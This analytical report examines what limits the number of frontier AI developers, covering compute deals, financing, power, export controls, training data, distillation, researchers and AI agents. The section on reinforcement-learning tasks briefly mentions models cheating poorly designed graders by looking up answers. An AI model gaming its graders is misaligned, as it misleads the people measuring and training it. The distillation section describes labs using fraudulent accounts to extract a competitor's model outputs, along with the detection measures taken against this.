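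Anthropic can't easily back out of its cloud deals. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. If Anthropic uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. It can cancel parts of the Microsoft deal if Microsoft fails to deliver capacity, and Microsoft has already told investors that some of the chips it rents from others are arriving late.

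These suppliers probably have little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting shares as mainly strategic business partners, which presumably include the cloud companies. The suppliers' power comes from deciding who gets capacity and when.

Competition between the suppliers limits their power. OpenAI signed up Google as a supplier in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic has written software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which makes it less dependent on any one of them. It says this took "years of significant investment", so a newcomer would start with fewer alternatives.

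### SpaceX rents its chips to a rival

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that it gained by acquiring xAI, along with part of the newer Colossus 2. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what xAI was using at the end of 2025. If a lack of chips had been the main thing holding xAI back, renting so many to a stronger competitor would have been odd.

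The price helps explain the deal. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year, or about $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent if the fee covered only Colossus 1. It also covers part of Colossus 2, so the real rate is lower. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so it paid roughly $2 an hour for each. SpaceX apparently expected to earn more by renting out the chips than by using them for its own models, which suggests that xAI lacked customers, researchers or both.

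Other explanations are possible. SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a large, predictable income was useful. Colossus 1 was also its older site, and SpaceX planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what xAI had used in total. A company that had given up on frontier AI would be unlikely to build that much capacity unless it planned to rent that out too.

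SpaceX seems to be moving in that direction. The original contract was worth up to $45 billion, and by October its deals with Anthropic had grown to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029. Google has also become a customer. Compute is therefore moving from a developer that trailed the frontier to two that lead it, which makes the frontier more concentrated even though nobody has bought a competitor.

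But SpaceX can cancel the original lease with 90 days' notice, so if its own models improved, it could take back chips that Anthropic was using to serve customers.

### Can developers borrow enough?

Anthropic's commitments show how much capital a leader now needs. These had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half falls due by the end of 2030 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments outside the official total.

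Anthropic's next payments look manageable. It owes $70.7 billion in the year from 30 September 2026, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice what it owes for the year.

The later payments depend on growth that is not guaranteed. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of the money however little compute it uses, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Amodei has said that Anthropic bases its compute orders on a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand falls short.

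Much of the borrowing behind Anthropic's data centres happened before its revenue grew sharply. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan to build computing infrastructure in the United States in November 2025, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced almost $50 billion of debt that other companies raised to carry out the plan.

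The largest part paid for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. The deal works as follows:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease the chips for five years.
2. A company created for this deal borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys the chips in stages and leases them to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the chips if it stops paying.
4. If selling the chips doesn't raise enough, Broadcom, which makes them for Google, covers the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit of about $29 billion.

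Lenders charged 5.75 per cent on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom backed, and 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion that it didn't back. The difference of 2.75 percentage points saves up to $660 million a year on that $24 billion of backed debt. The guarantee probably accounts for only part of the saving, because the lenders it protects also get repaid first.

A similar arrangement raised $15.2 billion for five data centres with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts. Developers borrowed to construct the buildings, Fluidstack will rent them for Anthropic's use, and Google promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack fails to pay.

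At these prices, a gigawatt costs about $45 billion to build, with $34 billion for the chips and $11 billion for the building. According to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which would cost about $63 billion to build at the same rate. Few companies have that much money to spare, but a developer can lease the chips instead. A lease like Anthropic's would cost about $7 billion a year plus interest for a gigawatt of chips.

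Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. This is convincing for Anthropic, and probably for OpenAI, since Broadcom and the investors want to reuse the structure of the first deal for more than 20 gigawatts of equipment by 2028. At that deal's price, the chips alone would cost about $690 billion.

The study gives much less evidence on whether a newcomer could borrow. Anthropic already had a frontier model and fast-growing revenue when the lenders agreed to pay for its chips, and they still lent only 13 per cent of the debt without Broadcom's support. A start-up with no customers would have to persuade both lenders and a guarantor. Google and Broadcom have a reason to help anyone who will use a lot of TPUs, so a new developer with a good reputation could get a guarantee. But they decide who gets one, and Google competes with every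 developer that asks.

Capital is most likely to be the bottleneck for capable independent developers outside China, such as Mistral, that lack both a rich parent company and frontier revenue. Meta, Amazon and SpaceX can all raise large sums, and more money probably wouldn't have helped them much in 2025. Chinese developers have raised billions but can't spend the money freely on the best chips. The independent developers are a small group, and there is little evidence about how close to the frontier more money would take them.

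### Electric power

A developer that rents compute pays for electricity as part of the price, so a power shortage raises its rent and delays delivery. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes.

The scarce input is a site that already has a large power connection, along with permits and equipment. A single site is often too small for a frontier AI developer. The five in Anthropic's deal range from 168 to 430 megawatts, so Epoch AI explains that the deal uses several companies to build in parallel instead of waiting for one to find every site.

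The wait for powered sites is a bigger obstacle than their price. The building makes up only about a quarter of the $45 billion cost of a gigawatt, so doubling its cost would raise the total by about 23 per cent, which wouldn't keep out anyone who could afford the chips. capefearadvisors found a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, signed by July 2026, for delivery during 2027 and 2028. If the leaders' compute grows fourfold a year, it grows eightfold in 18 months, so a newcomer that orders as much capacity as the leaders have today and receives it 18 months later will have an eighth of what they have by then.

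Power shortages also slow the leaders, and may slow them most because they want to add the most capacity. Power therefore seems to limit how fast the frontier moves more than how many developers can reach it. The evidence for this is thinner than for chips, because developers' contracts rarely show what they pay for power.

### Chinese developers and export controls

American export controls prevent Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips at any price. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If China's share was the same at the end of 2025, it had about 2 million H100-equivalents, only slightly more than OpenAI alone was using.

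China's largest AI data centres are also small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes one in Inner Mongolia that holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, a fifteenth of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The site needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.1 for OpenAI's data centres, so Chinese developers that use Huawei's chips need roughly twice as much electricity for the same peak speed.

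China can't quickly make up the difference itself. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data fast enough to keep them busy. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and expects the gap to fall to 11 times by 2028. But Nvidia also gets almost three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, and should get nine times as much by 2028. Multiplying the two ratios gives a gap in total computing power of about 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

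Allowing more exports would increase China's computing power much faster than relying on its own chip production. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, if the United States exported three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so three million would equal half the computing power the five leading developers were using at the end of 2025.

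Chinese developers are the clearest example of chips being the bottleneck. Moonshot has shown it can build a model three months behind the best and can raise money. It would probably reach the frontier, at least for a while, if it could buy as many chips as Anthropic at the same price.

Even so, export controls have not pushed Chinese developers far behind. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (spring 2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, while the United States kept a large lead in total compute. The United States has kept that lead, and Chinese models have come close to American ones but have not quite caught up.

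Export controls cover the sale of chips but not remote access to them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that Chinese customers can rent any number of advanced chips in foreign data centres, and that nobody outside the cloud companies seems to know how many they use. China's 10 per cent share of chips is therefore a minimum estimate of the share of compute its developers can use.

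Chinese developers can also train on Chinese chips, though this costs more. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects them to keep preferring Western chips for several years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China examines this claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

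Releasing a model's weights also saves its developer compute, because other companies can then run the model and pay for the chips that serve most of its users. Z.ai lost most of the traffic to one of its models this way within three weeks, but the model reached many more users than Z.ai could have served with its few chips.

### How followers manage with less

A developer needs less compute to follow than to lead. In 2025, Z.ai spent about an eleventh as much as Anthropic on research compute. Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year, so it was at Z.ai's 2025 level about 21 months earlier. If compute spending were all that mattered, Z.ai would have been about 21 months behind, but in October 2026 it was six or seven months behind in cybersecurity.

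The comparison is rough because it sets spending in one year against test results in the next, but the difference of more than a year is too large to come from timing alone. Distillation, published methods and better training techniques must account for most of it, and any chips that Z.ai rented cheaply would also help explain it.

Total compute also exaggerates the leaders' advantage in research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, while Z.ai used almost none of its compute for inference. Followers can also skip many of the experiments that take up most of a leader's research compute. Single training runs are small by comparison. Epoch AI calculates that a million H100-equivalents could handle dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once, though GPT-4 is almost four years old.

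This is a good argument that limited compute won't prevent a company from building a strong model, but a weaker argument that it won't keep the company from the frontier. Leaders can also adopt efficient methods, and they have more chips to use them on. When DeepSeek publishes a cheaper way to train, everyone can match last year's best model for less money, but followers don't learn from it how to build next year's.

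### Why compute can't keep growing fourfold a year

The leaders' compute is growing faster than the world's supply. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together used 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, and their compute kept growing a third faster than the total, they would use 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. They could reach that share only by renting from Google, which owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

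After that, the leaders could grow only as fast as chipmakers and data-centre builders could add capacity. New capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart and colleagues. For the leaders' compute to keep growing fourfold a year, annual spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, from about $1 trillion in 2027 to over $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks that is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

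Slower growth would help followers, since the leaders would stop pulling away in compute and followers could take several years to catch up. But it would also make chips, rather than money, the scarce input. Today a developer with enough money can outbid recommendation systems and other uses where chips are worth less. If two or three developers already used most of the world's chips, extra money would mainly raise the price of renting them, and a newcomer would have to outbid the leaders. Chips would then be the bottleneck for American companies as well as Chinese ones, and the companies that own the chips, above all Google, would have a lot of influence over who stays at the frontier.

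## Evidence on data and skilled people as the bottleneck

More chips probably wouldn't have put Meta or xAI at the frontier in 2025, so the companies must have lacked something else, most likely training data, people who know how to train models, or both.

### Text from the web, publishers and books

Developers pretrain their models largely on text from the public web, and a newcomer can download a lot of it for free. In *RL Environments are the new data labelling*, the blogger mtrajan writes that a large dataset was a competitive advantage in 2018, but that free collections such as Common Crawl, The Pile and RedPajama had ended this by 2023. The leading developers have an advantage in their secret methods of filtering and mixing the text, but it comes from their staff.

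Useful public text may also be running out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of good data as something that could hold back AI, but also cites work arguing that most new training methods let developers learn more from the same data. A shortage of public text would slow the leaders at least as much as the followers, so it would probably have little effect on the number of developers.

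Publishers and websites also license text. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year, and OpenAI's five-year deal with News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, is reportedly worth more than $250 million. Publishers can sell the same text to several developers, so a newcomer can buy licences too. Two licences like these would cost about $110 million a year. That is 0.3 per cent of the lower estimate of what Anthropic spends annually on everything except serving customers, but 18 per cent of the 2025 expenses of Z.ai, a smaller developer.

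Copyright claims can cost much more. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement equalled about 15 per cent of Anthropic's total expenses that year and 2.4 times Z.ai's total expenses.

A newcomer can avoid that bill by buying its books. The judge in the case had ruled that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, which American copyright law allows without permission, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Buying 500,000 books at $20 each would cost $10 million, plus scanning. Other courts may disagree, and if they required licences for all training, established developers could pay more easily than newcomers.

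### Data from users

A newcomer can't easily buy records of how people use AI models, such as the corrections they make or whether they keep the code a model writes. Developers collect these records from their own customers. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, mention that companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can use this data to build training tasks.

A developer without the right customers can work with a company that has them. Anthropic has partnered with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI has partnered with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. Other companies refuse to cooperate. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site.

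User data doesn't seem to determine which companies reach the frontier. ByteDance's Doubao app has a huge audience, yet ByteDance is not a frontier developer, although export controls also limit it. Followers that release their models' weights probably lose some user data to other companies that host the models. For example, other companies took over most of the traffic to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash and presumably got the usage records.

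### Training tasks for reinforcement learning

Developers increasingly pay for tasks made for reinforcement learning. Each task has an instruction and a grader, usually automatic, that scores the model's attempt. The model works in an environment, such as a copy of a travel site where it has to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that sell these environments. The table gives the prices they reported. The figure for a website copy comes from SemiAnalysis, which also reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them.

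| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Typical task | $200–2,000 |
| Unusually complex software task | up to $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the ordinary price |

A newcomer could therefore buy 50,000 tasks at $1,000 each for $50 million, but the compute to train on them would cost more. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts at each task and 500,000 tokens per attempt, at $15 per million tokens. One training run then costs $480 of compute per task. If the developer uses each task in five runs, the total is $2,400 per task, or $120 million for 50,000 tasks. Mechanize sells tasks, so it benefits if developers conclude that cheap ones waste money, but its compute estimate would have to be far too high for tasks to be the main expense.

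Estimates of what the leaders spend on tasks vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in the following year. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic, apparently the largest buyer, spends tens of millions a year with companies that specialise in coding and computer use. The figures may differ because Anthropic did not carry out the plan, or because it spent much of the money in-house or with other kinds of supplier. Even $1 billion would be about 5 per cent of the $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on R&D compute in 2026.

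Newcomers can buy RL environments from many companies. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35, and a co-founder of Prime Intellect describes a shared hub for environments in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*. But leaders buy exclusive rights to some tasks, and Barber and Denain report that developers are building more of their own, partly to keep their training priorities secret.

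High-quality tasks are harder to buy. Models learn to cheat a poorly designed grader, for example by looking up the answer, and sellers told Barber and Denain that preventing this takes many rounds of testing. Finding experts to write tasks was easier than managing them and checking their work. One founder also said that developers behind the frontier often prefer to train on examples of good answers, because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to set up. These problems mostly come from a shortage of experienced staff.

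Followers do have the advantage that they can buy tasks the leader has outgrown. A model learns from a task only if some of its attempts succeed and others fail, so developers look for a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent and may drop a task once the rate reaches about 70 per cent. Some tasks that are too easy for the leader's model will therefore still suit a follower's weaker one, and sellers can resell those that weren't exclusive.

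### Distillation

A follower can also get training data by distilling a stronger model. The stronger model can provide answers to imitate, sometimes with the reasoning behind them, supply training tasks, or grade the weaker model's attempts. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours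 of the model's release.

Anthropic competes with these companies and advocates export controls, so it isn't a neutral source. Outsiders also can't check the account records it relied on. But Wildeford and Bearman note in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns in the same month.

The data would have been very cheap, because the stronger model's developer had already paid to find out what good answers look like. At 5,000 tokens per exchange and $15 per million tokens, all 16 million exchanges would have cost about $1.2 million, less than 1 per cent of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025. Even exchanges ten times as long would have cost $12 million.

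Distillation probably saves followers a lot of time, but it is less clear how much of their progress comes from it. Moonshot has come closest to the frontier, although Anthropic attributed almost four times as many exchanges with Claude to MiniMax. Z.ai, another close follower, wasn't among the companies Anthropic accused. These companies may also have distilled other models, or Claude without Anthropic noticing.

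Anthropic says it has responded by building systems that detect suspicious patterns of use, sharing evidence with other developers and cloud companies, and verifying certain accounts more strictly. It is also trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. By most measures, followers have moved closer to the frontier in 2026, so these efforts haven't visibly stopped them, though they might have come even closer without the countermeasures.

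Anthropic also argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because distilling at scale requires advanced chips. That is true, but distillation also lets a developer with few chips skip expensive experiments, so it weakens the controls' effect on followers more than their effect on who leads.

### How scarce are the researchers?

There seems to be no published count of the people who could lead a frontier training run. At least ten developers are within a year of the frontier, and each must have a team that can run a very large training project. If each team has 20 to 50 senior people, an illustrative figure, there are already several hundred such people, in both the United States and China.

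Developers can also train new people quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total staff of frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, at least half of a company's staff at any time have been there for less than a year. But these figures include sales and other staff, so the number of senior researchers could have grown much more slowly.

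Pay offers suggest that the best researchers are very scarce. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few senior people had received offers that large. Meta reportedly also offered one young researcher about $250 million over four years.

These sums are small next to what the leaders spend on compute. An offer of $250 million over four years is $62.5 million a year. Anthropic spent about that much on compute every 14 hours in the third quarter of 2026. A researcher whose decisions make a $40 billion compute budget 1 per cent more productive is worth $400 million a year. The developers with the most compute therefore have the most to gain from the best researchers and can outbid everyone else, so a newcomer may lack researchers because it lacks capital.

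Researchers can also change employers easily. California, where many of the leading developers are based, doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Even if they take no confidential documents, staff who move bring their experience of what worked and what failed, which helps followers catch up.

Meta's case is the closest there is to a test of whether hiring can put a developer at the frontier. Meta spent heavily on researchers in 2025, when it had almost as much compute as Anthropic, and it regained some lost ground in 2026 without reaching the frontier. This suggests that a lack of skilled people was part of its problem. But its compute was probably growing at the same time, so the effect of hiring is hard to separate from the effect of compute.

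### Firms founded by departing staff

If experienced people were all a developer needed, a team that left a leading company could soon build a rival. The table lists seven well-known attempts.

| Firm | Founders came mainly from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | Became one of the three frontier developers |
| Character.ai | Google | Google hired its founders back in 2024 |
| Inflection | Google DeepMind | Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024 |
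| Adept | Google and OpenAI | Amazon hired its leaders in 2024 |
| Mistral | Google DeepMind and Meta | Still independent, but not at the frontier |
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI | Lost a co-founder to Meta in 2025 |
| Thinking Machines | OpenAI | Lost co-founders to Meta and OpenAI by early 2026 |

Of the startups with big-name AI founders, only Anthropic has reached the frontier. The others weren't short of talent or, by ordinary standards, of money. Safe Superintelligence, for example, raised more than $1 billion, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*. Axios attributed these startups' difficulties mainly to the compute, data and years of losses needed to compete, and expected the large companies to buy some of them.

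Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. If the cost of the largest training runs has kept growing 2.4-fold a year, a run in 2026 cost about 80 times as much as one in 2021. An equally talented team leaving today would need far more money to catch up.

Some of these firms may never have wanted to compete at the frontier. Axios noted that many chose areas they thought the large companies had neglected. Periodic Labs, led by a former OpenAI researcher, works on AI for science. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines are also young, so their record is weak evidence of how they will turn out.

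### Can compute replace researchers?

Most of these firms had experienced people but little compute, while Meta and xAI had plenty of compute but trailed the frontier. If more of one input could make up for a shortage of the other, several of these firms should have done better.

Economists measure how easily firms can substitute compute for researchers with the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which firms increase the compute they use per researcher when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a firm can largely replace one with the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and each is of little use without the other.

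Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and training compute from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. They got 2.58 from one model and −0.10 from another. A negative elasticity is impossible in their theory, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

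The table applies these estimates to a developer with as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of its compute. It uses Whitfill and Wu's formula for research effort, with the simplifying assumption that staff and compute matter equally.

| Elasticity | Compute per researcher if relative wages double | Research effort compared with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Rises sixfold | 46% |
| 1 | Doubles | 32% |
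| 0 | Unchanged | 10% |

The percentages are the same for a developer with the leader's compute but a tenth of its researchers. With an elasticity of 2.58, a developer that matches the leader in one input but has a tenth of the other can do almost half as much research, so there are several ways to stay close to the frontier. With an elasticity of zero, it can do only a tenth as much. A company with a huge data centre but few good researchers may then do best to rent out its chips, as SpaceX did.

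The two estimates conflict because they measure compute differently. The estimate of 2.58 uses total research compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and firms used much more of it per employee, so it looks as if they were replacing people with compute. The estimate of −0.10 uses the number of experiments a firm can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages, even as chips got cheaper. Staff and frontier-sized experiments therefore look like complements.

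Neither estimate is reliable. Adding training compute to the calculation changes the simpler model's result, which shouldn't happen if that model is right. The model with frontier-sized experiments has a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had only one reported figure for research compute and assumed that every firm used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. This fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments a firm can run, so the estimate can't reflect firms running more of them as prices change. It depends only on whether firms hired fewer people when wages rose relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

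Earlier work doesn't settle the question either. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed an elasticity of 1 between scientists and compute, then tested how much its results depended on that assumption. A 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. It proposes that developers randomly vary how much staff and compute they give research teams, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

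The histories of individual firms fit better with compute and skilled researchers being complements than substitutes. Meta's pay offers are easier to explain if more compute was worth little to it without better researchers, and firms founded by departing staff mostly failed to build frontier models despite their talent. But these are only a few cases, chosen because they are famous, and Chinese followers have done well with a small fraction of the leaders' compute, partly by learning from the leaders' work.

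### AI agents as research staff

Whitfill and Wu's data end before AI agents began to do much research work. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing the errors. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, reports how fast use by OpenAI's researchers has recently grown, measured by its value at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

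OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day is $1.75 million a year, more than Anthropic's average cost per employee. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported figures of up to $23,000 a day for top researchers. OpenAI's actual costs are probably lower, because its prices include a profit margin.

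Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. That means the share doubled about every 27 days, close to Emberson's estimate. Because a share can't exceed 100 per cent, it must have started below 1 per cent, and growth this fast can't continue for long.

Agents now do a lot of OpenAI's research work, but their success varies by task. In August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October they completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks writing code to run models for users.

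The gains in output are harder to measure. Epoch AI examined the work of 41 main contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. AI judges estimated that, in the second quarter of 2026, 8 per cent of the days on which they contributed produced work that would have taken an engineer without AI more than 24 hours, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have chosen to build less.

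Agents could ease the shortage of researchers for every developer. Any developer can rent them or run an open-weight model, so a newcomer needs fewer experienced engineers. A follower with 200 researchers would pay about $30 million a year, equal to 5 per cent of Z.ai's expenses in 2025, to match the median use of agents at OpenAI. But its agents would probably be weaker. If they were seven months behind OpenAI's, they would have completed only 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October instead of 46 per cent.

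Agents could also tie research more closely to compute. Whitfill and Wu show how this would work for an AI that can fully replace a researcher. The total amount of research labour would be

L = H + (A × K)/c,

where H is the number of human researchers, K is the compute available for running AI researchers, c is the compute that each one initially needs, and A measures how much more efficiently they run as methods improve. Suppose two developers each have 1,000 human researchers, and the richer one has enough compute to run 9,000 AI researchers. A rival with a tenth of that compute can run 900. The two had equal research labour before AI, but now the richer one has 10,000 researchers and the other has 1,900.

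This argument is stronger for the leaders because it holds whichever of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is right. If staff and compute are substitutes, compute can supply research labour directly. If they are complements, plentiful agents would soon run out of experiments to work on, and running more experiments also takes compute. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Companies that own many chips but have struggled to keep good researchers, such as Meta and SpaceX, could gain a lot.

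For now, people remain hard to replace in the most important research work. OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning accounts for very little of what its agents do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another, some of which only people can do. If people still had to do a fifth of the work and agents made the rest instant, research could go at most five times as fast. Senior researchers would then become more valuable until agents learned to do that fifth too.

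Much of the remaining work depends on what researchers call taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI models with human experts on taste and finds that the models' taste closely follows their general capability, with a change in the trend at OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If agents come to match the best researchers' judgment, a developer could need far fewer of those researchers and would also save compute by running fewer wasted experiments.

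Agents could also let a leader pull ahead for good if each improvement in AI made the next one easier. Cunningham and colleagues estimate when this would begin by multiplying three quantities:

1. A 1 per cent increase in research effort makes training methods about 1 per cent more efficient.
2. Each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index raises research effort by some fraction, e.
3. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises the capability index by about 0.065 points, which gives a multiplier of 6.5.

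Progress would speed up without any extra people or chips if 1 × e × 6.5 were greater than 1, which means e must be above about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues give a rough estimate of about 9 per cent since coding agents arrived, and say that e has been rising.

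## Forecasts: how many developers to expect by 2030

Frontier AI looks most like leading-edge chipmaking on six of the seven features in this table, and like an off-patent drug on the seventh, ease of imitation.

| | Drugs | Leading-edge chips | Large aircraft | Frontier AI | AI is closest to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D as a share of revenue | 21% (20 largest firms) | 40–60%, including factories (TSMC) | Roughly 10% | 27–45% (Anthropic, third quarter of 2026) | Chips |
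| Sunk share of investment | High, but firms can sell half-tested drugs | Nearly all | Nearly all | High, but developers can rent out spare compute | Chips |
| Separate markets | Many; the largest has 6% of sales | One main market | Two; the larger had 60% of revenue in 1997 | Probably one | Chips |
| Ease of imitation | Easy once the patent expires | Hard; SMIC was about five years behind in 2019 | Very hard; COMAC took 15 years to carry passengers | Easy; followers are about 3–7 months behind | Off-patent drugs |
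| Legal protection | About nine years of patented sales | Secrecy and experience matter more | Experience matters more | Mostly secrecy | Chips |
| Approval before sale | Yes | No | Yes | Not in the US or EU | Chips |
| Leading firms | 34–38 equal-sized firms overall, two in the GLP-1 class | Three, one dominant | Two | Three | Chips |

The aircraft R&D figure is a rough calculation. Two makers with five $10 billion programmes each would spend $100 billion on development. In 1997 Boeing expected airlines to spend $49 billion a year on large jets, so development would come to about 10 per cent of sales over 20 years.

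Sunk cost is the hardest factor to judge. A developer can rent out spare compute, but in a slump it might have to pay someone to take over its contracts, as IBM paid GlobalFoundries to take its factories.

Chips match six rows, but the rows differ in importance, so the count doesn't measure how much better a guide chips are than drugs. None of the three industries has both a few leaders and followers who arrive within months. The chip industry is therefore a reasonable guide to the number of AI leaders but a poor one to the number of followers.

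### Published forecasts

Gahntz, who advises a fund that campaigns for economic democracy, sorts possible AI markets by how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one. If models are interchangeable and cheap to build, the result is the "Generic AI" market described earlier. There are three other combinations:

- In "Brent Crude AI", models are interchangeable but expensive to build, so a few companies the size of Exxon sell much the same product.
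- In "Specialized Frontiers", general models are interchangeable, but companies with proprietary data keep a lasting lead in particular fields.
- In "Big AI", each generation needs more compute, data and money than the last, and the best models stay ahead of the rest.

Late 2026 looks most like the Big AI scenario. Costs are rising, and Anthropic's margin grew even as followers got closer. If the followers' lag shrank to a few weeks, the market would look more like Brent Crude, which is probably the hardest of the four scenarios to sustain. Companies with high fixed costs and identical products tend to cut prices until some leave the market. Oil producers are partly protected because none of them can supply the whole world, but AI developers would have the same protection only if chips stayed scarce.

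Gahntz argues that only one of the four scenarios, Big AI, would justify the current valuations of frontier developers. If that is right, investors are paying for the next generation of models on the assumption that this scenario comes true. Gahntz also expects companies that sell chips and compute to do well in every scenario.

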